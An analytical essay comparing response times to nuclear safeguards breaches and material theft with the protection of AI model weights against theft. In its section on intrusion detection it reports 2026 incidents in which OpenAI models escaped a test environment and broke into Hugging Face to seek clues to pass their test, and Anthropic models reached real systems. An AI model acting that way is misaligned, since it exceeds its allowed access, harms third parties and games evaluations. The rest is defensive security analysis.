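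The state can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the meantime. It has to give three months' notice, which is the only response time the treaty itself provides, and explain which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Its comprehensive safeguards agreement lasts only as long as its membership, so a government could build up bomb material legally, give notice, and be free of inspectors three months later.

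The table shows how long the main steps took in four cases. The figures in brackets are months since the first warning.

| Case | First warning | Board finds non-compliance | Board reports to the Council | Next UN nuclear sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, first crisis | September 1992: discrepancies in its declaration | 1 April 1993 (7) | 1 April 1993 (7) | None |
| North Korea, second crisis | December 2002: removal of seals and cameras | 12 February 2003 (2) | 12 February 2003 (2) | 14 October 2006 (46) |
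| Iran, after the exposure of Natanz | August 2002: announcement by an exile group | 24 September 2005 (37) | 4 February 2006 (42) | 23 December 2006 (52) |
| Iran, undeclared sites | February 2019: samples from Turquzabad | 12 June 2025 (76) | 9 September 2026 (91) | 27 September 2025 (79), through the JCPOA |

### North Korea

North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but the agency's samples indicated that North Korea had reprocessed fuel several times. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. In a May resolution, the Council asked North Korea to reconsider but set no penalty, and China still abstained. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have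 taken effect.

The crisis got worse in May 1994, when North Korea began unloading its reactor in a way that destroyed evidence of how much plutonium it had made. The United States sought sanctions and considered bombing the site. That October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. Brad Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, gave sanctions much of the credit. The Council had not imposed any, so presumably the prospect of them was enough. The response took about two years and came too late for whatever plutonium North Korea had already separated, but it stopped further production for eight years.

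The warning in the second crisis was very clear. The Agreed Framework collapsed late in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In December North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled its inspectors. In January it left the treaty, claiming that only one day remained of the notice period it had begun in 1993. The Board reported North Korea to the Council a month later. The Council discussed the matter in April 2003 but took no action.

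North Korea said it had finished reprocessing its 8,000 stored fuel rods by the end of June 2003, which would have yielded roughly 25 kg of plutonium, or three significant quantities (SQ). When Siegfried Hecker visited in January 2004, he found the storage pool empty. North Korea tested a bomb on 9 October 2006, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions five days later. Better inspections would not have helped, because detection was already almost immediate.

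### Iran and the automatic return of sanctions

The Board took three years to find Iran in non-compliance after the exposure of Natanz. Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment in 2003, and the Board held off while they negotiated. It made its finding after Iran resumed uranium conversion in 2005. The Council imposed its first sanctions 52 months after the exposure, a delay that was tolerable only because Iran had barely begun to enrich uranium.

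The negotiators of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) tried to make the next response faster. A party that accused Iran of a serious breach would first go through a dispute process:

- 15 days in the deal's Joint Commission
- 15 days for foreign ministers, an advisory board, or both
- 5 days for the Commission to consider the advisory board's opinion

If this failed, the accuser could notify the Security Council. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Under this mechanism, known as snapback, Russia and China could no longer use their vetoes to block sanctions, because any permanent member that wanted sanctions could veto the resolution to keep them lifted.

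The whole process would take 65 days. With a breakout time of a year, that left about ten months for detection and for the sanctions to have some effect. By 2025, Iran's breakout time had fallen to less than a week, which made the process far too slow.

A state also had to start the process. Iran exceeded its uranium limit in July 2019. The United States tried to restore the sanctions in August 2020, but most Council members said it had lost the right to do so by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany had opened a dispute in January 2020, but did not notify the Council until 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the mechanism was due to expire. They had reason to hesitate, because Iran had stated in the deal that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop complying. The sanctions returned on schedule on 27 September, more than six years after the breach and three months after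 the bombing of Iran's enrichment plants. Russia and China refused to recognise them.

Snapback was also a restorative measure in Iklé's sense, since it brought back only the sanctions Iran had faced before the deal. Iran could lose the trade it had gained under the deal, but the American sanctions of 2018 had already taken away much of that.

The Board took even longer to act. After its finding of 12 June 2025, it put off reporting Iran to the Council in September, November and the following March, according to ABP Live. The Board voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 to three with eight abstentions. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the finding concerned old uranium traces at undeclared sites, but that the resolution also cited a June 2026 demand that Iran declare its remaining enriched uranium.

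Russia and China both voted against the referral and can veto any new sanctions. In Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group says some governments saw the referral as a way to add legal pressure to the economic pressure and naval blockade Iran already faced, but he calls it "an exercise in futility". He is probably right about the Council. UN sanctions had already been back in force for a year, at least for governments that recognised them.

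### Is a year's warning enough?

The table gives little support for the American belief that a year would be long enough for both detection and response, at least if the response has to come from the UN. The Council did not impose sanctions within a year of the first warning in any of the four cases. Sanctions also take time to work. Almost seven years passed between the first UN sanctions on Iran and the interim agreement of November 2013. Responses can be slow outside nuclear safeguards too. An American think tank's study of undisputed treaty violations (NIPP 2018) includes a Soviet radar that remained an issue from 1983 to 1993.

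But these cases may be a poor guide to how governments would respond to an open dash for a bomb. Governments often moved slowly because they thought they had time, or because they were negotiating. The Council can act quickly when nobody doubts what has happened. It imposed sanctions on Iraq four days after the invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, and authorised force in November. The coalition attacked in January, five and a half months after the invasion. The invasion was evident without laboratory results, and no permanent member used its veto.

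A year therefore looks long enough to respond to an obvious breach if the Security Council's permanent members agree or some governments are prepared to act without them, but too short to respond to a disputed one. Even an obvious breach may not bring a response in time. In North Korea's second crisis, the breach was plain from the first week, but the United States was about to invade Iraq, China opposed sanctions, and nobody was willing to risk a war in Korea.

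### Can military readiness make weeks enough?

Even if diplomacy needs many months, governments might accept a much shorter breakout time as long as somebody is ready to attack. Israel's strike on Iran in June 2025, the day after the Board's finding, offers some support for this. An operation of that size takes months to prepare, so the vote is very unlikely to have prompted it, but the strike shows that a prepared air force can act within days. No other response could have been fast enough for a breakout time of less than a week.

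Readiness of this kind depends on conditions that often do not hold. The attacker has to know where the material is and be able to reach it. It also has to base its decision on ambiguous evidence. In 2025, for example, American analysts did not think Iran was actively building a weapon. The other side must also be unable to retaliate too severely. The United States considered striking North Korea in 1994, but Seoul was within range of North Korean artillery, and American planners expected a war to cause enormous casualties.

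Even a successful attack may have to be repeated. The strikes of June 2025 added about six months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb, according to American estimates. Eight months after the strikes, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again.

The strikes also ended inspection at the most important plants. Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before the strikes. Afterwards, the IAEA could say only that it believed more than 200 kg of this remained at one site, according to The Straits Times. In its November 2026 report, the agency acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation but also blamed Iran's lack of cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

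The attacks added about six months to the time needed to complete a breach, but they may have added more to the detection lag. If Iran moved some of its uranium in the summer of 2025, inspectors had still not discovered it by December 2026. Satellites and spies can make up for some of the lost ability to detect a breach, and governments that rely on force would have to depend on them heavily.

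## Guarding against theft that is faster than detection

A thief who breaks into a plutonium store may be gone in minutes, whereas governments can spend months deciding how to deal with a state that shuts out inspectors. Stopping the thief depends on physical protection, which is the state's responsibility, not the IAEA's.

The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), the fifth revision of INFCIRC/225, advises states and their regulators on how to set up and maintain a protection system. According to an Australian government paper, *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*, INFCIRC/225 has no legal force of its own, but some bilateral agreements make it binding for material supplied under them. An American export rule reproduced by FindLaw requires countries that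 receive American nuclear exports to provide protection at least comparable to what the fifth revision recommends. Bunn, Holgate and colleagues, in *IAEA Nuclear Security Recommendations (INFCIRC/225)*, call that revision a significant improvement, partly because it was the first to recommend protecting the digital systems that physical protection and reactor safety rely on.

Stocktaking comes too late to stop a burglar. If the operator of a store counts its containers every Monday and a thief takes one on a Tuesday night, nearly a week passes before anyone notices, and by then the container may be in another country. The police can still use the count to learn what to look for. (A count would not help if the thief had copied something, such as the weights of an AI model, because nothing would be missing.) Physical protection therefore has to interrupt the theft while it is happening. The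 timing condition is the same as for diversion by a state, but with seconds or minutes instead of months.

### The critical detection point

The standard method for designing such protection comes from Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Its staff began building models of physical protection in 1974, according to *Safeguards Methodology Development History* (Chapman, Bennett and colleagues, 1979). One result was the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, or EASI, which Bennett designed to run on a programmable pocket calculator (*EASI*, 1977). Garcia's textbook, *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), has a chapter on EASI.

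An analyst picks a route that a thief might take and lists every obstacle along it, such as a fence, a door and a vault. For each obstacle, the analyst estimates how long it would delay the thief and how likely its sensors are to detect him. The analyst also needs the guards' response time, which starts with the first alarm and includes checking that the alarm is real, alerting the guards, and getting enough of them to the thief.

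An alarm is useful for stopping the theft only if the thief still needs longer to finish than the guards need to arrive. Aragon (2013), in *Physical Protection System Design*, defines the critical detection point as the last detection point on the route where this is true. The chance of interrupting the thief is the chance that at least one sensor detects him at or before that point. If the sensors work independently and their detection probabilities up to that point are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then:

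chance of interruption = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × …

Suppose a route has three sensors. The delay remaining at each sensor is the time from when the thief reaches it until he has the material in his hands.

| Sensor | Chance of detection | Delay remaining | In time for a 120-second response? | In time for a 200-second response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | 50% | 300 seconds | Yes | Yes |
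| Middle | 80% | 150 seconds | Yes | No |
| Inner | 90% | 60 seconds | No | No |
| **Chance of interruption** | | | **90%** | **50%** |

If the guards need 120 seconds, the middle sensor is the critical detection point. The thief escapes timely detection only if both the outer and middle sensors miss him, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 per cent. If the guards need 200 seconds, only the outer sensor gives them enough time, so the chance of interruption falls from 90 to 50 per cent.

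The inner sensor is the best of the three, but it adds no protection in either case. The detection rate alone can overstate how well the store is protected. Together the sensors detect 99 per cent of thieves, but with the slower guards, half of the thieves would still get the material.

The same numbers show which improvements are worth paying for when the response takes 200 seconds:

| Change | Chance of interruption |
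|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Make the inner sensor perfect | 50% |
| Add 60 seconds of barriers before the outer sensor | 50% |
| Add 60 seconds of barriers between the outer and middle sensors | 50% |
| Add 60 seconds of barriers after the middle sensor | 90% |
| Cut the response time to 140 seconds | 90% |
| Raise the outer sensor's chance of detection to 90% | 90% |

An extra wall outside the first sensor gives the guards no more time to respond, because the thief can start earlier and get through it before being detected. NNSA's *PPS Design* (2025), training slides from the US agency responsible for nuclear security, lists "delay after detection" as a principle. The wall between the outer and middle sensors does delay the thief after the first sensor, but an alarm from that sensor already gave the guards enough time.

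### Complications

The example assumes that the sensors fail independently. If the outer sensor misses every thief that the middle one misses, perhaps because the same trick defeats both, the two together detect 80 per cent of thieves instead of 90. This is a reason to combine different kinds of sensor.

It also treats every time as exact. Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a chapter from a training course, uses this simpler version for teaching and explains that EASI itself also includes the probability that an alarm reaches the guards and a normal distribution for the delay and response times. If 5 per cent of alarms fail to reach the guards, the 90 per cent chance of interruption in the example falls to 87. If the delay and response times all have a standard deviation of 30 per cent and the average response takes 120 seconds, the chance falls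 from 90 per cent to about 77, because guards who respond to the middle sensor have only 30 seconds to spare and will often be late. With an average response of 200 seconds, it stays at about 51 per cent.

Analysts often allow for uncertainty by assuming a very fast and skilled thief. Wyss and Hendrickson, two Sandia researchers, argue that this makes the delay times highly conservative and often unrealistic. They say the traditional method adds up the time for each task and makes little allowance for how stress and a long sequence of tasks slow people down. They are probably right that real thieves would usually take longer, but a plan that depends on that extra time would not protect against a competent thief.

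The thief also chooses his route, and a large site may have hundreds of ways in, so analysts using this method rate the whole site by its weakest route. If one route has a 90 per cent chance of interruption and another has 40 per cent, the site scores 40, and spending more on the stronger route does not raise the score. For theft, analysts may also have to consider the way out. A hundred ways in and a hundred ways out make 10,000 combinations, which is why Sandia uses software to analyse them.

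Protection looks better if the estimate includes the time the thief needs to escape. If the thief in the example needs another 90 seconds to leave, the guards have 150 seconds after the inner sensor detects him, and with a 120-second response the chance of interruption rises to 99 per cent. But the thief would already have the material when the guards confronted him. Sandia's course describes stopping him before he removes it as the more conservative goal, which seems right for any material a thief could use in a bomb.

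Thieves can use stealth, force or deceit, and each changes the figures. Whether a sensor detects the thief matters before the critical detection point, and how fast he works matters after it, so a cautious planner should assume that he is quiet up to that point and fast from then on.

Guards who arrive in time may still lose the fight. Sandia uses "probability of neutralisation" for the chance that guards stop a thief once they have interrupted him. If they have a 90 per cent chance of interrupting him and an 80 per cent chance of then stopping him, their overall chance of success is 72 per cent. The course still teaches the shortcut of multiplying a calculated chance of interruption by a figure from a crude combat model, but warns that it is "now-discredited". American sites instead use computer simulations and exercises with mock attackers.

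These exercises have limits too. *iFAN Ecosystem* (2026), which describes simulation software for nuclear plants, says that traditional analysis still relies heavily on static models and on field tests under tightly constrained conditions. An attack on the computers that run the alarms is especially hard to model this way. Analysts know roughly how long a locked door will delay a thief, but they can't make a similar estimate for a password, which he might already have. Sandia National Laboratories (2005) found that adding computer security makes a system's behaviour more complex and harder to model.

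### Insiders

The method works worst against people with authorized access. Suppose an employee in the example is allowed through the outer and middle sensors. Only the inner sensor can detect the theft, and it leaves the guards 60 seconds to respond when they need 120. The chance of interruption is therefore zero, even though the sensor has a 90% chance of detecting him.

Sandia's course teaches that every plant must plan for an insider who acts alone or helps outsiders. Employees can use some mix of knowledge, access and authority to bypass parts of the system. In 2007 the course still used worksheets to analyse insiders acting alone, because its route software was built for outsiders.

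A common countermeasure is a rule that nobody may handle the material alone. A colleague can then raise the alarm before an employee has removed anything. The rule fails if the two are working together, or if they trust each other enough to stop paying attention.

An employee can also steal a little at a time, as in protracted diversion. Suppose he needs 20 trips and a detector at the exit has a 10 per cent chance of catching him each time. If the chances are independent, he has a 65 per cent chance of being caught within the first ten trips and an 88 per cent chance of being caught before he finishes. Even a poor detector is therefore useful against repeated thefts, and stocktaking has more time to reveal the loss. But the chances may not be independent, because an employee who has found a reliable way past the detector can use it on every trip without adding to his risk.

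### Six remedies

If someone can complete a breach before anyone can respond, a better sensor at the point of the breach adds little protection. Six other measures can help, and most apply to states as well as thieves.

The most direct way to guard against such theft is to slow it down. *Access Delay*, another chapter of Garcia's textbook, points out that few sites can afford to post guards beside everything of value, so barriers have to hold the thief until guards come. Spent fuel provides some delay by itself, because it is heavy and so radioactive that a thief would need shielding and lifting equipment. This protection weakens over the decades as the radioactivity declines. Added barriers also get in the way of staff, and a plant cannot lock its workers in during a fire. The barriers hardly delay an insider who is authorized to open them.

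Guards can also be stationed closer to the material or travel with it. A truck cannot carry vault walls, so in Sandia's course, drivers and escorts in and alongside the vehicle respond almost immediately to an attack on a shipment. But a larger group of attackers can defeat a small escort, so relying on one for a faster response may lower the chance of neutralisation. An insider who knows the guards' plans could also help to divert the guards.

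A breach can be detected before it begins if the preparations are found. This would have been the best chance of stopping Iraq's crash programme in 1990, when engineers were installing equipment before any fuel had gone missing. Police may also catch a gang while it is recruiting an employee or buying explosives. But preparations are often ambiguous or well hidden, and an insider may need almost none beyond his normal work.

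Sometimes the owner can manage with less nuclear material, or none. Since 1978 an American programme has helped research reactors switch from highly enriched to low-enriched fuel, so that the highly enriched uranium can leave the site. The 2015 deal applied the same idea to a state by limiting Iran's stock of enriched uranium. However, reducing a stock does not help much against theft unless the remainder is too small for a bomb. A store that goes from 80 kg of plutonium to 40 kg still holds five significant quantities (SQ), and a thief may be able to take one just as quickly as before. Removing material also exposes it to theft during transport, though only once.

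Another possibility is to convert the material into a form that thieves cannot readily use in a bomb. Under a 1993 agreement with the United States, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from weapons into fuel for American power reactors. Thieves would need an enrichment plant to make a bomb from this fuel. Dilution is probably the strongest protection against theft, including theft by insiders, because it still works if every guard and sensor fails. It is much weaker against a state with centrifuges, because most of the enrichment work needed for a weapon has already been done to make reactor fuel. It also does not work well for plutonium, because nobody has found an equally effective diluent that cannot be removed chemically.

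Even if these measures fail, the fear of being identified later may deter a theft. Laboratories can compare the isotopes and impurities in seized material with samples from known plants and sometimes work out where it was made. After North Korea's test in 2006, President Bush warned that the United States would hold it fully accountable if it passed nuclear weapons or material to anyone else. Such a threat is credible only if investigators have samples to compare. Knowing where material was made also does not identify the thief, so a government might be blamed for material that somebody stole from it.

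Deterrence by attribution also does little against a group whose members expect to die or never to be found. It should work better on an insider, who has a job, probably has a family nearby, and is on a short list of people with access. A weekly count comes far too late to stop him, but it can still narrow that list to the people who were on duty that week.

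## Theft of AI model weights

A trained AI model consists of its weights, billions or trillions of numbers stored in computer files, and whoever copies those files has the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models to themselves and let customers use the models over the internet.

This arrangement lets the company watch for misuse. In 2026 Anthropic found that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned their accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that Anthropic could do this partly because its models run on a system it oversees. A thief could run a stolen model on his own machines and remove its safety constraints. Microsoft and NVIDIA describe a similar problem with models whose weights are public. Their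 joint paper, described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), warns that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once other organisations hold the weights.

### How long copying takes

The time needed to copy a model depends on the size of the files and the speed of the connection:

copying time = (number of parameters × bits per parameter) ÷ connection speed

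Each parameter is one of the numbers that make up the weights. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte (eight bits) each, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits:

| Connection speed | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days |

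Companies rarely publish the size of their closed models, but a trillion parameters is a realistic figure. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released openly in 2025, is about that large. Storing each parameter in two bytes would double all the times in the table.

A breach usually takes longer than the copying alone, because an outsider first has to reach the weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) divides an attack into three phases. In the first, the attacker gets in, for example through an employee's laptop, a supplier's software or a cloud server. In the second, he extends his access until he can reach the weights, and in the third he sends them out. An alarm in either of the first two phases can still prevent the theft. If the connection runs at 10 gigabits a second and the security team needs an hour to respond, an alarm set off by the copying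 comes too late. The critical detection point, a term also used for plutonium stores, then lies before the copying starts.

### How weights differ from fissile material

| | Fissile material | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| What a theft leaves behind | A smaller stock | The original, unchanged |
| Smallest useful amount | Roughly one significant quantity (SQ) | Usually the whole model |
| Work needed before use | Conversion to metal, then assembly of a weapon | Loading the model onto suitable hardware |
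| Making more | Each bomb needs more material | Further copies cost almost nothing |
| Recovery | Seizing the material ends the threat | Other copies may remain |
| Loss of value with age | Very slow | Newer models may overtake it within months |
| Stopping a theft in progress | Guards have to reach the thief | Software can cut the connection |

The last two differences help the defender, as does the thief's need for a nearly complete copy. Half a model is usually of little use because each answer depends on calculations throughout the model. The other differences help the thief. Even with plutonium metal, a bomb-maker needs about a week to make components, while a thief with the right computers ready could probably start using a stolen model within hours or days. Governments would have almost no time to act between the end of the theft and the first use.

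Recovering stolen weights is the hardest part. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the model kept circulating. A spy would keep the stolen copy private, but investigators who found it could not be sure it was the only one.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that the IAEA's model transfers badly to AI because inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, while AI capabilities have no physical equivalent. Theft poses a slightly different problem. Weights are easier to measure than plutonium, since a computer can check that every bit of a file is present and unchanged. Unlike the material balance at a reprocessing plant, that check has no error, but it can't show whether a second copy exists elsewhere.

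The owner therefore has to detect the copying or the intrusion that leads to it. If both go unnoticed, the owner may never learn of the theft.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

The best general figures on how long intruders go undetected come from Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that investigates break-ins. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the intruders Mandiant investigated in 2025 went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who typically get hired under false identities.

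The figure for espionage is probably the better guide to a theft of weights. Criminals who want a ransom have to make themselves known, but a state that has stolen a model has every reason to stay quiet. The median espionage case lasted 122 days, long enough for an intruder to copy a terabyte at only 0.76 megabits a second. The BRICKSTORM malware remained in place for nearly 400 days.

Mandiant's cases come from many industries, so the medians may not fit an AI laboratory. Laboratories probably monitor their networks more closely than most companies, but they attract more capable attackers. The medians cover only the time taken to notice an intrusion and exclude any further time needed to learn what was taken. Kutscher warns that many companies keep logs for only 90 days. After a longer intrusion, a company may be unable to work out how it began or how far it went.

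In 48 per cent of all Mandiant's investigations, someone outside the organisation detected the intruder first. An outsider might recognise a stolen model if the thief sold access to it, but probably not if an intelligence agency used it privately.

Several incidents in 2026, none of them a theft of weights, show how long AI companies can take to notice what is happening on their own systems. In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out a cyberattack in a closed environment. Conger's *Autonomous Threat* reports that the models found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because they inferred that it might hold clues to passing the test. OpenAI's later technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. According to *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Hugging Face announced on 16 July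 that it had detected an autonomous attack, and OpenAI disclosed days later that its models were responsible.

Hugging Face therefore detected the attack within five days of its start, which compares well with Mandiant's median. OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, nine days after the attack began. In that time, a connection of 100 megabits a second could carry almost ten terabytes. The comparison is a little unfair, because a laboratory presumably watches its weights more closely than a test environment. But OpenAI ran the environment and knew a cyberattack test was under way, and it still identified the attacker only after the victim had raised the alarm.

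Four Anthropic models also got into real computer systems, after an error in tests built with an outside partner left them connected to the internet. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. According to Anadolu Agency, the first disclosure came on 30 July and concerned tests going back to April. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts to identify the four cases (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). These records made it possible to reconstruct events months later, but the longest session had already been long enough to copy a terabyte at 100 megabits a second.

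Another incident involved a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. The access happened on 18 June and was discovered only in August, at least six weeks later. It was reported on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

### Has anyone stolen a leading model?

The public record for 2025 and 2026 contains no confirmed theft of weights from a leading laboratory. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because a successful spy would copy the weights, leave the originals in place, and have no reason to disclose the theft. The known cases involve other kinds of information.

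The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced that the FBI had arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 on a charge of planting a hidden audio recorder. The charge is not a conviction. According to the Reuters report *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* (2026), someone plugged the device into a television in an executive conference room on about 28 September, and OpenAI found it on the 30th. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had taken weights, source code or customer data. The detection lag of about two days is very short, but OpenAI had a physical device to find, and copying files leaves no such object behind.

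The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, resembles a protracted diversion. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said he moved more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over about a year. The files described the hardware and software of data centres used to train AI models, and he later founded a company in China that proposed to build such systems.

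The legal response was slow. A jury convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets in January 2026, almost three years after the end of the copying period the court considered, May 2022 to April 2023. The judge later overturned a separate conviction for economic espionage and sentenced him to just under a year in prison. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department has also imposed sanctions on his business network while he appeals. Punishment this late might deter an employee who expects to be caught, but it cannot stop anyone from using the stolen material.

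Companies also complain of "distillation attacks", in which somebody collects a model's answers to train another model to imitate it. This can transfer some of the model's abilities, but it does not copy the weights.

### Limiting outbound data

Slowing the thief down is the first of the six remedies for a breach that is faster than the response. It suits model weights unusually well because they are so large. In May 2025, Anthropic announced preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its weights. Its security systems can block a connection when unusual traffic suggests that somebody is copying the weights.

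The table shows how much of a one-terabyte model a thief would have copied out before the connection was cut. The first column is the detection lag plus the response time, counted from the start of copying.

| Time until the connection is cut | 10 gigabits a second | 100 megabits a second | 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 75% | 0.75% | Less than 0.01% |
| 1 hour | All | 4.5% | 0.05% |
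| 1 day | All | All | 1% |
| 14 days | All | All | 15% |
| 122 days | All | All | All |

At 10 gigabits a second, only an automatic system is fast enough to stop the theft. At 100 megabits, a security team that answers alarms at night has a good chance. With a limit of 1 megabit, copying the weights would take about three months, so even Mandiant's overall median of 14 days would be short enough. In terms of the vault example, the limit adds delay after the last sensor.

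A business would find it hard to operate under a very low limit. Each token (a word or part of a word) takes up roughly four bytes. If a model writes 50 tokens a second for each customer, 1 megabit a second is enough for about 600 customers at once. A million simultaneous customers would need 1.6 gigabits a second, and a connection that fast could carry the weights in 83 minutes. A large company would therefore need separate limits for different machines and kinds of traffic. Engineers also have legitimate reasons to move whole models between data centres.

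Anthropic did not claim to have solved this, but said it expected to reach limits low enough to make undetected copying very difficult "over time", even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. It has not published the limits, so outsiders cannot place Anthropic in the table. A useful side effect of the work was that Anthropic had to learn how data was leaving its systems. It also said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. Limits on network traffic do not stop someone from carrying a storage device out of a building, which is a reason to combine the limits with physical security.

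### Fewer people and fewer copies

Nuclear plants use two-person rules against insiders, and AI companies can do the same. Under Anthropic's system, an employee who needs access to the weights has to authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much this can help. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of being recruited, blackmailed or otherwise turned, and that these chances are independent:

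| People with access | Chance that at least one is compromised in a year | Chance that at least two are |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39% | 9% |
| 50 | 5% | 0.1% |

Cutting the number of people by 90 per cent reduces the first risk by a factor of eight. If a theft also requires two compromised people, the risk falls from 39 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. The real gain is smaller, because a busy colleague may approve a request without thinking and one recruiter may approach several people. The calculation also leaves out hackers who take over employees' accounts, although Anthropic notes that two-party control also makes a single compromised account less dangerous.

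Companies can also keep fewer copies of the weights. Every data centre that holds a copy adds more machines and staff to protect, and a thief can target the least protected one. Anthropic requires partners who host its models to have equivalent controls, including insider protection and checks on access. Removing the least protected copies first helps most, but a company with customers around the world cannot easily serve them all from one data centre.

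Delaying a new model is a more drastic version of the same idea, because nobody can steal weights that do not exist. In its 2026 filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed the first stage of training a new frontier model to strengthen protection against theft of weights and intellectual property. NDTV puts the delay at more than a month. Anthropic also warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, which suggests that a single company would find it hard to rely on them.

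### Encryption in the hardware

Hardware encryption is the closest equivalent to diluting highly enriched uranium, because it makes a successful theft less useful. A technique called Confidential Computing can keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the chips that run the model. A thief who copied the stored files could not use them to run the model.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, discuss such features mainly as a way to check compliance with treaties. They note that some versions are already common because they improve cybersecurity. But they also describe unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, including suppliers that the user cannot trust, and say that insecure chips may have to be replaced. They want independently vetted designs for encryption and tamper protection, which the makers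 of leading AI chips would then adopt.

Encryption is easier to reverse than dilution, because anyone with the right key can decrypt the weights almost immediately. Limits on outbound data rates that work for weights are useless for keys, since a typical 256-bit key would take about a quarter of a millisecond to send at 1 megabit a second. Encryption therefore protects the model only if the hardware never releases the keys.

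### RAND's security levels and current practice

In 2024 RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo and colleagues, which proposed five security levels. Each is defined by the attackers it should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable state cyber agencies |
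| SL5 | The top-priority operations of those agencies |

The report recommended most of the measures described above, including keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access and using confidential computing. It also concluded that protecting weights from the most capable states would take years of further investment.

Anthropic's 2025 standard, ASL-3, is meant to protect weights against most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and states running untargeted campaigns. It includes more than 100 new controls, and 5.2 per cent of Anthropic's staff worked on security or related tasks when it took effect. States that specifically target the company are outside its scope, as are about ten non-state groups with comparable abilities.

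ASL-3 also does not promise to stop "sophisticated insiders", though the two-person rule applies to many of them. Anthropic uses the term for anyone, regardless of skill, who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. ASL-3 therefore comes close to RAND's SL3 for outsiders but falls short of it for insiders.

Anthropic justified the exclusions by arguing that a model at this level would not make such attackers much more dangerous. That argument is reasonable for a state that already has a biological weapons programme, but less convincing when the state wants the model for cyberattacks or for its own AI industry.

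A more recent risk report from Anthropic still lists model weight security among its safeguards for ASL-3 models. The decision to delay training suggests that the company considered its existing protection inadequate for the next model. Outsiders must rely largely on what companies choose to disclose, and Rost criticises voluntary commitments of this kind because nobody outside the company can verify them or impose consequences. However, disclosing the defences in full detail would help attackers.

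### Reporting deadlines

Governments have begun to require AI companies to report serious incidents:

| Rule | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights | When the company becomes aware of the breach |
| New York's RAISE Act, in effect from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | When the company determines that a safety incident has occurred |
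| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the company discovers the incident |

The EU code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

All three ordinary reporting deadlines are longer than the 22 hours needed to copy a terabyte at 100 megabits a second. This matters little, because it is the company that has to stop the copying. A report can help the authorities look for the stolen model, warn likely targets and check whether the same intruder has entered other laboratories.

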